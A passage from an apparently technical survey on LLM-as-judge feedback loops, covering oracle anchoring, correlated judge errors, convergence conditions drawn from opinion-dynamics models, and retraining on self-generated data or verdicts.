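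Automated oracles often behave like a reused label. *CoEvo* (2026) trains a model against a rule engine that always returns the same verdict for the same query. If a rule is wrong, the verdicts based on it can be wrong too, and repeating the query can't average out the error. The engine can abstain when a question falls outside its rules, which keeps some wrong labels out of the training loop.

With a reused label, the best weight depends only on the judge's squared bias and the label's variance. The damped judge's own limit is off by 0.30, so its squared bias is 0.09, and the label's variance is 0.04. The oracle's share in the final score should be 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.04), or 69%, which corresponds to λ = 0.31. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) derives the same kind of weight for a one-off correction averaged over N personas, Δ² / (Δ²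 + τ²/N), where Δ is the true size of the correction and τ²/N is the variance of its estimate. Both formulas require a bias that nobody knows exactly. Labeling a sample of items twice, independently, gives an estimate of σ, since the variance of the difference between the two labels is 2σ², but the judge's bias is harder to estimate when the labels may be wrong.

### When the oracle is systematically wrong

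Extra labels can reduce scatter, but they don't help if all of them are wrong in the same way. Suppose the oracle's scores differ from the truth by up to b, and measure d at the truth instead of at o. The derivation above then gives

distance from the truth ≤ ((1 − λ)d + λb) / (1 − (1 − λ)L).

At λ = 1 this equals b. Raising the anchor weight always brings the damped judge's limit closer to the oracle, but not always closer to the truth.

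With an oracle fixed at 0.70, the damped judge settles at 0.746 for λ = 0.4 and at 0.70 for λ = 1. In a single round, the judge is off by only 0.06 and the oracle by 0.10. But the judge's error accumulates to 0.30 in the loop while the oracle's stays at 0.10, so the oracle is more accurate in the long run. If the oracle errs in the opposite direction, at 0.50, the result is exactly the true value of 0.60 when λ = 0.375, because the two errors cancel. An evaluator who saw only the scores couldn't know that this was the right weight.

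Some systematic error comes from measuring the wrong thing. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calibrates judges against what it calls an operational oracle. It assumes that this oracle matches what the people affected by the evaluation value, and treats the choice of oracle as a governance question outside its scope. If that assumption fails, the mismatch is part of b, and collecting more labels from the same source does not reduce it.

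Random errors do less damage when a system trains on pass-or-fail verdicts than when a loop averages scores. In this kind of training a program checks each answer and rewards the ones that pass, and the update compares an answer with others to the same question. Undeserved passes raise the reward of the whole group, so the comparison removes them. As *Checking the Checkers* (2026) sets out, what remains is a learning signal scaled by

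1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate).

A checker that wrongly passes 30% of bad answers and wrongly fails 30% of good ones provides 40% of the signal of a perfect checker. In the model analysed in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), learning with a weaker signal is slower but moves in the same direction, as long as the signal is positive. At zero, learning has no direction, and below zero, wrong answers come to dominate.

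Experiments fit the milder half of this prediction. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model on unit tests with artificial errors. Peak test scores were 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, 0.869 with both at 30% and 0.781 with both at 50%. At 50%, the verdicts on correctness are random, so they can't account for the 0.781. Because these are peak scores from a single random seed, small differences between them mean little.

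The theory assumes that a checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, but real test suites accept wrong answers more often on some tasks than on others. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families on suites that accept too much and found no increase in accepted wrong answers, as the theory predicts for a suite that still separates right from wrong on average. However, the suites accepted wrong answers on much the same tasks for each family, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.75 between families. An oracle with a good average error rate can therefore still regularly accept wrong programs on particular tasks, and an anchor on one of those tasks would hold the score at the wrong value.

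Faulty labels also distort the judge's measured error, and therefore the choice of λ. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and the judge and the human labellers each misjudge 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, the judge will disagree with the labels 18% of the time, so its measured error will be nearly twice its true error. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to recover the judge's true error rates from such data when the humans' error rates are known. The method requires the judge's and humans' errors to be independent given the correct answer. If the judge and the labellers misjudge the same answers, the measured error is zero, and an evaluator would conclude that the loop hardly needs an anchor.

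### A second model in place of the oracle

Shared errors are most likely when the "oracle" is another language model, an appealing choice because it can label every item in every round at little cost. If that model shares the judge's mistakes, its b points in the same direction as d in the anchored operator, so the two terms add up instead of offsetting each other.

Hossain and colleagues measured an error correlation of 0.56 for frontier judges. At that correlation, averaging a judge equally with an equally accurate stand-in reduces the error variance to 78% of the judge's own, compared with 50% if their errors were independent. A less accurate stand-in may not help at all. When errors are independent, even a very noisy stand-in improves the average a little if its weight is small enough. But at a correlation of 0.56, a stand-in whose errors have a standard deviation more than about 1.8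 times the judge's makes the average worse at any positive weight.

The errors that judges share often lean in one direction. On the 51 items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, 51% of the mistaken verdicts were "contradiction", although this was the right label for only 16.5% of the items in the set. Averaging over more such judges would preserve that lean. Using a different type of judge may not remove it either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, language models explicitly told to heed scope and negation still repeated nearly all of a decision model's confident errors. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, one system looked significantly better than another only when the dependence between judges was ignored.

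In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested how much the choice of stand-in matters. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrote eight answers to each prompt. They measured the quality of the chosen answer against two anchors, both reward models (models trained to score answers), one built on Llama-3-8B and the other on Mistral-7B. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with exact answers, the rank correlation between the two anchors was 0.42. On open-ended prompts it was −0.21, so the anchors tended to rank the answers in opposite orders.

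The measured loss, or regret, also depended on the anchor. Regret is the gap between the anchor's highest score for any available answer and its score for the chosen one. It averaged 3.8 under one anchor and 6.1 under the other on GSM8K, and 4.0 and 7.3 on open-ended prompts. Some of this difference may reflect the two models' scoring scales, but a difference in scale can't make a correlation negative. GSM8K has exact answers, so the anchors could be checked independently. When at least one of the eight answers was right, the anchors ranked a right one first 73% and 66% of the time. Open-ended prompts have no such check, so the experiment doesn't show which anchor was closer to the truth there, or whether either was close. A third test, on the programming benchmark HumanEval, failed because none of the small model's programs passed, which left the oracle no way to rank them.

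Afrin and Shihab also prove that noise in a stand-in looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. If the stand-in has an independent error η, subtracting its score from every judge's score adds −η to every estimated error. This leaves the disagreement between the judges unchanged but raises the apparent variance of their average error by the variance of η. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, a noisy stand-in raised the estimate to as much as 1.626.

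Using two anchors can remove this artefact. The evaluator computes the judges' errors against each anchor separately and takes the covariance between the two sets of errors. Noise that belongs to only one anchor drops out, and in the simulation the estimates stayed between 0.621 and 0.623 at every noise level. The correction works only if the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. An exact-answer check paired with a model might meet this condition, but two reward models trained on similar data probably would not.

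Certifying an upper limit on the judges' error variance also takes a great deal of data. Afrin and Shihab tried to do this on GSM8K with 80 pairs of answers, using exact answers as one anchor and a reward model as the other. The typical variance estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, which made the limit useless. They estimated that a useful limit would need around 100,000 pairs.

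### What scores cannot reveal without labels

Judges can be unanimous and still wrong, and Afrin and Shihab prove that an error shared by all of them can't be detected from their scores alone. If we assume that an answer's quality is higher by h and every judge's error is lower by h, the scores don't change. Only outside evidence or an assumption about how judges err can show which assumed values are right.

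Ranking systems demands less than scoring them, and sometimes it is possible without labels. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, worked out when. If a judge only passes or fails answers, suppose it passes right answers at a rate s and wrong ones at a lower rate a. A system that is right a share p of the time then receives passes at the rate

a + (s − a)p.

This rises with p, so ranking systems by passes gives the true ranking if s and a are the same for every system, even if the judge is quite inaccurate. If a judge treats only its own answers differently, two judges and four systems are enough to recover the ranking. In either case, the values of p and the residual bias remain unknown.

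With three or more grades, even the ranking can be impossible to recover. Suppose a judge gives system A grades of 1, 2 and 3 on 45%, 45% and 10% of its answers, and system B the same grades on 50%, 30% and 20%. If the judge is accurate, B leads with an average of 1.70 to A's 1.65. But if the judge is harsh, and marks half of the answers worth 2 down to 1 and half of those worth 3 down to 2, the same grades imply that the true shares of answers worth 1, 2 and 3 are 10%, 70% and 20% for A, and 40%, 20% and 40% for B. A then leads by 2.1 to 2.0. The judge treats both systems alike in each case, and no amount of further grading by this judge would show which case is true.

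How often this matters depends on the data. Vossler and colleagues re-estimated rankings on five benchmarks under progressively weaker assumptions about the judges' consistency. On GPQA, MT-Bench and SummEval, the new rankings correlated above 0.95 with the originals. On Omni-MATH and MMLU-Pro, the correlation fell to 0.86 and 0.77 under the weakest assumption. Systems on Omni-MATH had similar grades, so small changes in the assumptions about the judges could reorder them. Conventional 95% intervals, which account for sampling error but not uncertainty about the judge, contained the true rank of only 37% of the systems on Omni-MATH. Intervals that accounted for both contained it for 74%, still short of 95%.

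Pairwise verdicts have a similar problem. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines a common correction for judges that favour elaborate answers. The correction fits a model in which a verdict depends on each answer's quality plus a bonus for elaboration, then subtracts the bonus. The data can't separate quality from the bonus, because making every elaborate answer a little better and the bonus equally smaller leaves the probability of every verdict unchanged. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the model fit equally well with any size of bonus, even with 26 times as many comparisons. The corrected scores therefore depend on the assumption that elaboration and quality are unrelated. When this is roughly true, the correction works. For five biased judges, it added 20 to 32 percentage points to the share of the truly best answers they found. But if better answers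 also tend to be longer, the correction removes real quality from the scores.

A small amount of ground truth is enough to test the assumption. Xu and colleagues applied the correction only if it improved agreement with a set of trusted labels. With ten or more labels, this rule accepted no harmful corrections in 6,000 simulated decisions, although they put the upper limit on its true error rate at 6%. When the evaluator controls how answers look, another test is to show the judge the same content in a plain and an elaborate version. Both versions are equal in quality, so any preference must be bias.

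## Anchoring only some items or only some rounds

The anchored operator needs a trusted label for every item in every round, although ten labels may be enough to test a correction. Evaluators often have labels for only some items or consult the oracle only in some rounds.

### A separate weight for each item

Give each item i its own anchor weight λᵢ, with λᵢ = 0 for an item that has no label. Let Λ be the matrix with these weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let I be the identity matrix. The anchored operator becomes

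A(v) = (I − Λ)J(v) + Λo.

For a linear judge, J(v) = Mv + b, one round turns the difference between two lists, v − w, into (I − Λ)M(v − w). The loop therefore converges to one limit from every start if and only if

r((I − Λ)M) < 1,

where r is again the spectral radius. Multiplying by I − Λ shrinks row i of M by the factor 1 − λᵢ and leaves the rows of unlabelled items as they were.

If the judge scores each item using only that item's earlier score, M is diagonal and the condition splits into a separate condition for each item. Labels on half of the items then have no effect on the other half. With the amplifying judge, unlabelled items still move to 0 or 1, however strongly the evaluator anchors the rest. Partial coverage can stabilise an unlabelled item only if its score depends on the scores of labelled items. This can happen when a judge grades a batch side by side, or when its prompt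 includes the earlier scores of similar answers.

### The chain of influence

The simplest judge that links items computes each new score as a weighted average of earlier scores, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. M contains the weights and b is zero. Without labels, this judge has no single limit, because it leaves any list of equal scores unchanged.

With labels, the loop has a single limit exactly when every item either is anchored, meaning it has a positive anchor weight, or is connected to an anchored item by a chain of influence. In such a chain, each item's new score gives weight to the next item, and the last item is anchored.

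The chain is necessary because items without one can give weight only to each other. (Giving weight to any other item would complete a chain.) If all their scores rise by 0.1, their averages in the next round also rise by 0.1, and the difference never shrinks.

The chain is also sufficient. Each score is a mixture of labels and starting scores. With n items, the shortest chain has at most n − 1 links, so after n rounds part of every score comes from a label. For every item, the weights on the starting scores therefore add up to less than 1. Let c be the largest of these sums. After n rounds, two loops with different starting scores are at most c times as far apart as they were at the start, and every further n rounds multiply the gap by at most c again.

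If every item influences every other, directly or through other items, a single anchored item is enough. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), a study of group discussions in which some members defend their opinions, uses this case, with the condition in the same form as above. The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) calls items that no label reaches "oblivious". They may settle on values that depend on their starting scores, or they may never settle, as when two items swap scores in every round.

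### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

The averaging loop with anchors comes from sociology. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, modelled people who repeatedly revise their opinions in response to one another, while the circumstances behind their initial opinions keep affecting them. When the two influences have weights that add up to 1, the rule is

yₜ₊₁ = αWyₜ + (1 − α)y₁,

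where y₁ lists the initial opinions and W contains the weights that people give one another. This is the anchored operator with people in place of items, initial opinions in place of labels, and an anchor weight of 1 − α.

In that version everyone has the same anchor weight, so if the weight is positive, everyone is anchored and no chain is needed. Friedkin's *Social Influence Network Theory* describes a later version with a separate weight for each person, so some people can have no anchor. Frasca, Ravazzi and colleagues (2013) showed in *Gossips and Prejudices* that a chain from each person to an anchored person is sufficient for convergence. Parsegov, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2015) proved in *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* that these chains are also necessary for a single limit. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks.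 Part I* (2017) gives a short proof of both results.

The analogy is limited because the model doesn't require initial opinions to be true. It explains how a group reaches agreement or lasting disagreement, and would work the same way if everyone started out wrong.

For an averaging judge, each settled score is a weighted average of the labels, where a label's weight is the probability that a random walk stops at its item. The walk starts at the item being scored. At each item i, it stops with probability λᵢ and otherwise moves to another item with a probability equal to the weight the judge gives that item. *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026) analyses the case where the labelled items have λ = 1, so their scores stay fixed and the other scores settle between them. Suppose four items form a line and the two at the ends have labels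 of 0.9 and 0.3. If the judge gives each middle item the mean of its two neighbours, the middle items settle at 0.7 and 0.5. These scores are right only if the true scores change evenly along the line.

A weighted average also can't leave the range of the labels. Friedkin and Johnsen (1997), in *Social positions in influence networks*, regard this as a strength, because opinions that leave the initial range would contradict their experimental evidence. But it restricts an evaluator. If every labelled item is worth between 0.5 and 0.8, an unlabelled item worth 0.2 will end up at 0.5 or above, so the labelled items should cover the whole scale.

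In an example from the same paper, every member of the group has an anchor, but the limit is still far from the anchors. Eight people form two cliques, and the only link between the cliques joins two people who both start at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. With an anchor weight of 0.25, these two settle at 32.5 and 67.5, because each moves towards their own clique. If the eight people were items, each anchored to its correct label, two items of equal quality would end up 35 points apart.

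Influence through chains also spreads mistakes. In Friedkin's simulations, based on surveys of school policy groups, reversing one administrator's estimated starting preference cut the expected share in favour of one funding rule from 61% to 6%. An item that many others depend on is the most useful one to label correctly, but also the one where a wrong label does the most harm.

### Two items and one label

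Suppose a judge gives each of two items the mean of their two earlier scores, and only item 1 has a label, with weight λ. The new scores are

v₁ → (1 − λ)(v₁ + v₂)/2 + λo₁

v₂ → (v₁ + v₂)/2.

Item 2 stops changing only when v₂ = v₁. Putting this into the rule for item 1 gives v₁ = (1 − λ)v₁ + λo₁, so v₁ = o₁. Both scores settle at item 1's label, whatever the weight and the starting scores.

Suppose the true scores are 0.6 for item 1 and 0.3 for item 2, and only item 1 has a label. If λ = 0.5 and both items start at their true scores, item 2 rises to 0.45, 0.49 and 0.52, then converges to a stable score of 0.60, which is 0.30 too high. Without the label, both items would have settled at 0.45, each wrong by 0.15, so the label corrects item 1 but doubles the error on item 2.

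A larger λ speeds up convergence without changing the limit. The spectral radius of (I − Λ)M is 1 − λ/2, so the distance to the limit eventually shrinks by a quarter in every round at λ = 0.5 and by half at λ = 1. Only a label on item 2 can correct item 2, but a weak one can make item 1 less accurate. With exact labels and λ = 0.5 on both items, the scores settle at 0.525 and 0.375. Item 2 is closer to the truth, but item 1, which was exactly right, is now off by 0.075.

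### Averaging combined with amplification

A judge may average related scores and then exaggerate the result. Parsegov and colleagues derived a condition that covers this case. If the judge multiplies its averages by a factor c and adds a constant, the anchored loop has a single limit exactly when

c × r((I − Λ)W) < 1.

For the two items above, this means c(1 − λ/2) < 1. At c = 1.25, the weight on item 1 must exceed 0.4, twice the threshold that would apply if both items had labels. Once c reaches 2, even λ = 1 on item 1 can't guarantee convergence. Chains of influence are therefore enough for convergence when the judge only averages, but when it amplifies, the anchoring must also be strong enough to outweigh the amplification.

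Parsegov and colleagues developed the condition for people with opinions on several connected topics, but it also applies to a judge whose score on one criterion affects its score on another. A matrix C describes how the topics affect one another, and r(C) replaces c in the condition. In one of their examples, four people discuss fish in general and salmon in particular. One person's opinions stay fixed at 75 for fish and −50 for salmon, where a negative number means dislike. Another person starts at 25 on both. When the topics are separate, this person ends at 60 for fish and −19.3 for salmon. When each topic affects the other, the loop is still stable, but this person ends at 39.2 for fish and 12 for salmon, so their final opinion of salmon is positive instead of negative.

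The condition also assumes that a person's anchor weight is the same for every topic. An evaluator with labels for only one criterion has to treat each item-criterion pair as a separate entry in v and compute the spectral radius of the full matrix.

### Language models with fixed anchors

Language models that learn from one another don't follow a linear rule, but similar results hold for them. In *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, Vojnović (2026) studied a network of agents that each adjust a model to their own preference data. An agent's belief is a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. In the fixed-anchor version, each agent has a reference that never changes, such as a validated checkpoint, and updates its belief in three steps.

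1. It takes a weighted average of the current beliefs of the agents it observes.
2. For each answer y, it computes R(y), the probability that its annotators would prefer y to an answer drawn from that average.
3. It multiplies the reference's probability for y by exp(R(y)/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

The temperature β does the work of the anchor weight, since a large β keeps the agent close to its reference.

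The update has at least one fixed point at every temperature by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because it is continuous and maps valid beliefs to valid beliefs. If the beliefs that an agent observes change by ε, its own belief changes by at most ε/(2β). When every β is above 1/2, the update is therefore a contraction, so the fixed point is unique and the beliefs converge to it geometrically from any start.

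Vojnović also gives a weaker sufficient condition, r(B⁻¹W) < 2, where r is the spectral radius, W contains the weights that agents give one another, and B⁻¹ divides each agent's row by its temperature β. Under this condition, a strongly anchored agent can compensate for a weakly anchored one. For example, if two agents observe only each other and have temperatures of 0.3 and 1, the spectral radius is about 1.83, so the fixed point is unique even though one temperature is below 1/2. When the condition fails, the fixed point may still be unique, but Vojnović reports a case in which two agents with different preferences have three fixed points.

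The agents generally end up with different beliefs. They can agree only on a distribution that every agent's update leaves unchanged. With n agents and m answers, this gives (n − 1)(m − 1) equations in m − 1 unknowns. Three agents and three answers give four equations in two unknowns, which have a solution only by coincidence. Even agents with the same reference and preferences generally disagree if their temperatures differ, because each scales R(y) by a different amount. The model has no ground truth, so neither a single fixed point nor a lasting disagreement is evidence that any agent is right.

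The chain condition also applies when each agent's reference is an average of its neighbours' beliefs and a fixed standard determines the quality of answers. If all the agents update, they usually end up putting all their probability on one answer. If some never update, and every other agent has a chain of attention leading to one of them, the beliefs converge to limits that give every answer some probability and don't depend on the updating agents' starting beliefs. In Vojnović's example, two agents give 20% of their attention to a frozen checkpoint and 80% to themselves. The checkpoint strongly favours one answer and the agents mildly prefer another, but they end with 71% of their probability on the checkpoint's answer. Each agent carries over 80% of its log-probabilities from round to round, so its own preference counts 1/0.2 = 5 times, just as the damped judge's error of 0.06 accumulated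 to 0.30.

### Consulting the oracle every k-th round

An evaluator can reuse a stored label in every round without collecting it again. Timing becomes a problem when the item changes, such as when a system rewrites its answer, because each new version needs another expert opinion or slow test run.

Suppose the oracle enters only in every k-th round. The judge works alone for k − 1 rounds, which can stretch the gap between two lists by up to L each time, and the round with the oracle multiplies it by at most (1 − λ)L. Over the full cycle the gap is certain to shrink if

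(1 − λ)Lᵏ < 1.

For L = 1.25 and λ = 0.5, the left side is 0.977 at k = 3 and 1.22 at k = 4, so k can be at most 3. Even at k = 3, convergence may be very slow, because the bound guarantees a 100-fold reduction in the gap only after 195 oracle rounds.

When this condition holds, the loop converges to a repeating cycle of up to k different scores. The table shows the amplifying judge with an exact label of 0.6. Each cycle begins with the score right after an oracle round.

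| k | λ must exceed | Cycle at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.80, 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.80, 0.90, 1 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.80, 0.90, 1, 1 |
| 7 | 0.79 | starts at 0.80 and rises to 1, or starts at 0.30 and falls to 0.02 |

At k = 4 the condition fails, but every starting score still converges to the same cycle. For this label, a second cycle appears only at k = 7. An evaluator can't rely on this margin without knowing the label in advance. For an item with a label of 0.4, the same judge already has two stable cycles at k = 4, one that returns to 0.70 after every oracle round and another that returns to 0.20.

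If the judge scores items separately, the evaluator can also rotate which items it checks. With L = 1.25 and λ = 0.5, checking a different third of the items each round means each item is checked against the oracle once every three rounds, which is just often enough for convergence.

### Random timing

Checks may also come at irregular times, for example when experts review whatever they have time for. Suppose that in each round the oracle enters with probability p, independently of the other rounds. After many rounds it has entered in a share p of them, so the average factor per round is at most L(1 − λ)ᵖ. Two loops with different starting scores but the same checks are certain to come together if this is below 1, which means

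p > ln L / −ln(1 − λ).

For L = 1.25 and λ = 0.5, the minimum p is 0.223 / 0.693, or about 0.32. That means one check every 3.1 rounds on average, the same frequency that limits k to 3 on a regular schedule. Under a stricter condition, L(1 − pλ) < 1, the expected gap shrinks by a fixed proportion every round, but this requires p above 0.4. Random checking sometimes leaves many rounds in a row without a check, and the judge can greatly amplify differences during them.

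When updates happen at random times, the scores usually don't settle. Frasca and colleagues studied a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model in which one randomly chosen person at a time consults another. The opinions keep fluctuating, but each person's average opinion over time converges to a fixed value. With suitable weights, these values match the limits of the original model, in which everyone updates at once. Parsegov and colleagues extended the result to several connected topics.

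For a linear judge with random oracle rounds, the average score over time converges to the score that a constant anchor weight of pλ would produce. The damped judge with λ = 0.5 and p = 0.4 therefore averages 0.733, the same score that a weight of 0.2 in every round would produce, which is still 0.133 too high. An evaluator should report this running average because the latest score depends heavily on how long ago the last oracle round was.

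The links between items can also change over time, as in *Opinion evolution in time-varying social influence networks with prejudiced agents* (2017). The argument about chains still works if at least a fixed share of a label reaches every item in every block of, say, 20 rounds, but a chain that forms only once isn't enough.

### Full resets

An oracle round with λ = 1 replaces the score with the label and erases everything that came before. The condition (1 − λ)Lᵏ < 1 then holds for every finite k, so a full reset always bounds the error, however strongly the judge amplifies. But the error can grow until the next reset. If the label is exact and the judge adds an error of at most d to a correct list, the error j rounds after a reset is at most

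d(1 + L + L² + … + Lʲ⁻¹) = d(Lʲ − 1)/(L − 1)

when L is not 1, and jd when it is.

The amplifying judge, with d = 0.05, drifts from 0.60 to 0.888 in the four rounds after a reset, an error of 0.288, which equals the bound. The damped judge adds a larger error in its first round but reaches only 0.777 after four. To keep the error within 0.1, both judges would need a reset after every round. At a tolerance of 0.2, the amplifying judge can run for three rounds between resets and the damped judge for four.

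An inexact label makes the drift worse, because the judge amplifies the label's error along with its own. If the reset puts the score at 0.65 instead of 0.60, the amplifying judge's score reaches 1 in four rounds.

When the evaluator checks the scores also matters. Right after an exact reset, labelled items have no error only because their scores are copies of the labels. A validation run at that point would show no error, but a system trained on the scores between resets would have learned from errors of up to 0.288.

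## Judges and systems retrained on their own verdicts: theory and experiments

A full reset corrects the stored scores but not a system that has already trained on the wrong ones. Retraining the judge also changes J. Two theorems, one about generative models and one about predictions that influence what they predict, show when this kind of retraining converges. Experiments from 2026 show what can happen when a model's own verdicts are used as its training signal.

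### Generators trained on their own samples

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied models that learn to produce data such as images. The first model trains on n real examples and generates g synthetic examples for every real one. The next model starts from the first, trains on both the real and synthetic examples, and generates a new synthetic set. The real examples stay the same in every round.

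A model retrained without real data can lose all variety. Suppose the model is a bell curve, refitted in each round to n numbers drawn from the previous curve. The fitted standard deviation is on average slightly too small, and this shortfall compounds over the rounds. With n = 10, the expected standard deviation halves about every 25 rounds, and with n = 100 about every 275. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the spread goes to zero for any sample size and any number of dimensions.

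Keeping enough real data prevents this. Their main theorem guarantees stability when

g(1 + Kw/α) < 1/2.

Here w is the distance between the real data and the best model of the chosen type, α measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from that model, and K limits how much this sharpness varies between data points. If the condition holds and the first model starts close enough to the best one, later models converge to the best one geometrically. When the best model fits the real data perfectly, w is zero and the condition becomes g < 1/2, which means that real examples make up more than two-thirds of the training set.

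The theorem assumes unlimited samples, and its condition is sufficient but not necessary. The mean of a bell curve with a known spread shows how cautious it is. Refitting gives

new mean = (real mean + g × old mean) / (1 + g),

which is the anchored operator with L = 1 and λ = 1/(1 + g). When L is 1, any positive anchor weight is enough, so the mean converges for every finite g. At g = 1/3 the distance to the limit falls by three-quarters in each round, while the theorem guarantees only a half. With limited samples, a second theorem shows that the models stay near the best one without settling on it, because each round adds new sampling and training errors.

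The experiments used real images from two datasets, CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs) and FFHQ-64 (70,000 faces). For one strong image generator, retraining on the photographs was stable at every ratio tested, up to one synthetic image per real one. On the faces, it was stable only below about one synthetic image for every two real ones. Every generator that trained only on its own output got worse.

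### Predictions that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies a different loop, in which a model's predictions change the outcomes it is later retrained on. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains on the new outcomes, it gets a different model, which changes the outcomes again. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from its use gives the same model.

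Retraining converges to a single stable model if the data react weakly enough. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states the condition as ε < γ/β, or

εβ/γ < 1.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature. Suppose two models are a distance δ apart. Their data distributions are at most εδ apart, so the slopes of the two resulting losses differ by at most βεδ. Because each loss has a curvature of at least γ, the lowest points of the two losses are at most βεδ/γ apart. One round of retraining is therefore a contraction when εβ/γ is below 1. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions does not hold.

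A stable model may not be the best one. In their example, a model predicts a coin flip from a feature x equal to 1 or −1. The chance of heads is 0.5 + (μ + εθ)x, where θ is the model's parameter, and the model predicts 0.5 + θx. Each retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, so θ settles at μ/(1 − ε), but the loss is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = ε = 0.2, the stable θ is 0.25. When x = 1, the model then predicts heads with probability 0.75, and heads comes up 75% of the time. With the optimal θ of 0.33, the model predicts 0.83 when the true rate is 0.77, but its squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes the coin more predictable.

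Some problems have no stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which the best parameter is 1/2 but retraining never converges. Neural networks are also difficult because their loss is generally not convex in the parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the problem by letting the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters.

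Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, also prove that retraining on data kept from earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems. Similarly, a score loop can show the judge the average of the last two lists of scores. The overcorrecting judge, which otherwise alternates between 0.1 and 1, then settles on the true score of 0.6. The amplifying judge still moves away from the true score, because the average of two drifting scores drifts in the same direction.

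### What carries over to judges

Both proofs are contraction arguments, like the one for the anchored operator. The share of real data in the first theorem corresponds to the anchor weight, and εβ/γ in the second corresponds to L. Judges differ in where the fixed point lies.

In Bertrand and colleagues' analysis, the best model is a fixed point at any ratio of synthetic to real data, because unlimited samples from that model do not move training away from it. In the residual-bias bound, this means d is zero, and the real data only have to keep the loop stable. For a judge, d is usually above zero, so the ground truth also has to counteract a bias that returns in every round.

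The theorem also assumes that the synthetic data are a representative sample of the model's output. A judge trained to reproduce an unfiltered sample of its own verdicts would change little, whether those verdicts were right or wrong. Methods such as Meta-Rewarding keep only the verdicts that the model prefers. If its preferences are wrong, this selection makes the judge less accurate, even with unlimited samples.

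In performative prediction, the prediction changes the outcome, so the stable coin model is right about the coin it has influenced. A judge's verdict doesn't change whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. If the labels drift towards the judge's verdicts the way the coin drifts towards the model's prediction, the loop still settles at 0.25, but the true value stays at 0.20, and the difference of 0.05 is error.

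The performative model fits judges better when the answers, rather than the labels, change in response to the judge. A system trained on a judge's scores writes different answers for each version of the judge. If an oracle labels the new answers in every round and the loss meets the theorem's assumptions, retraining converges to the best available judge for the answers written in response to it. However, the answers may change too sharply for this result to hold. A search that keeps only the top-scoring answer can switch to a very different one after a tiny change in the scores.

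### Noise in the verifier and in the loop

Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, asks whether a single update improves a model on average. The model generates answers, a verifier scores them, and the scores determine the direction in which the parameters move. Chojecki treats this direction as the ideal one multiplied by an alignment a, plus random noise from the generator and the verifier. True performance then rises on average if

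a > (h/2)(a² + N_G + N_V).

Here h is the step size times the curvature of the performance function, and N_G and N_V are the variances of the generator's and the verifier's noise, relative to the squared length of the ideal direction. The left side represents the expected gain from moving in a useful direction, and the right side the loss from overshooting and noise.

Suppose a = 0.5, h = 0.08 and N_G = 10. If the verifier is as noisy as the generator, the right side is 0.81 and the condition fails. With an exact verifier, such as a proof checker, the right side drops to 0.41 and the condition holds. Chojecki concludes that a model checking its own answers faces a "Hallucination Barrier", because it is about as noisy when it verifies as when it generates.

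But for any positive alignment, a small enough step satisfies the inequality and so avoids the barrier. In the example, halving the step size reduces the right side to about 0.41 even with the noisy verifier. Larger batches of answers would also reduce the noise. Systematic error is a more serious problem, because the theorem assumes that it is negligible and the argument for the barrier takes a to be close to 1. Both assumptions are doubtful for a model that favours its own mistakes.

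Wu, Yu and Yin (2026), in *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, look at the noise that remains after a loop has settled. If each round multiplies the expected distance to a resting point by at most q and adds noise of at most s, the expected distance after many rounds is at most

s / (1 − q).

This has the same form as the range within which the anchored loop fluctuates when the judge and oracle vary. In one series of revisions to an abstract, the changes between drafts shrank quickly and then levelled off, which fits q = 0.40 and s = 0.0021, values that give a floor of 0.0035. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a single series doesn't establish that the process is a contraction. A direct test would start from several different drafts and measure whether they come closer together, though they could still converge on a bad abstract.

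Once a feedback loop has converged, more rounds of the same feedback won't reliably lead to a better result. Wu and colleagues distinguish between changing the loop's current state and changing its rule. Replacing one score with an oracle's label changes the state, while retraining the judge on that label, or keeping the label in its prompt, changes the rule.

They also derive a minimum amount of outside information needed to make an escape more likely. Limits of this kind follow from a general inequality. Suppose the loop would leave its current region in the next round with probability p₀ if left alone, and with probability p₁ after some outside input. The input must then shift the distribution of the next state by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one distribution departs from another) of at least

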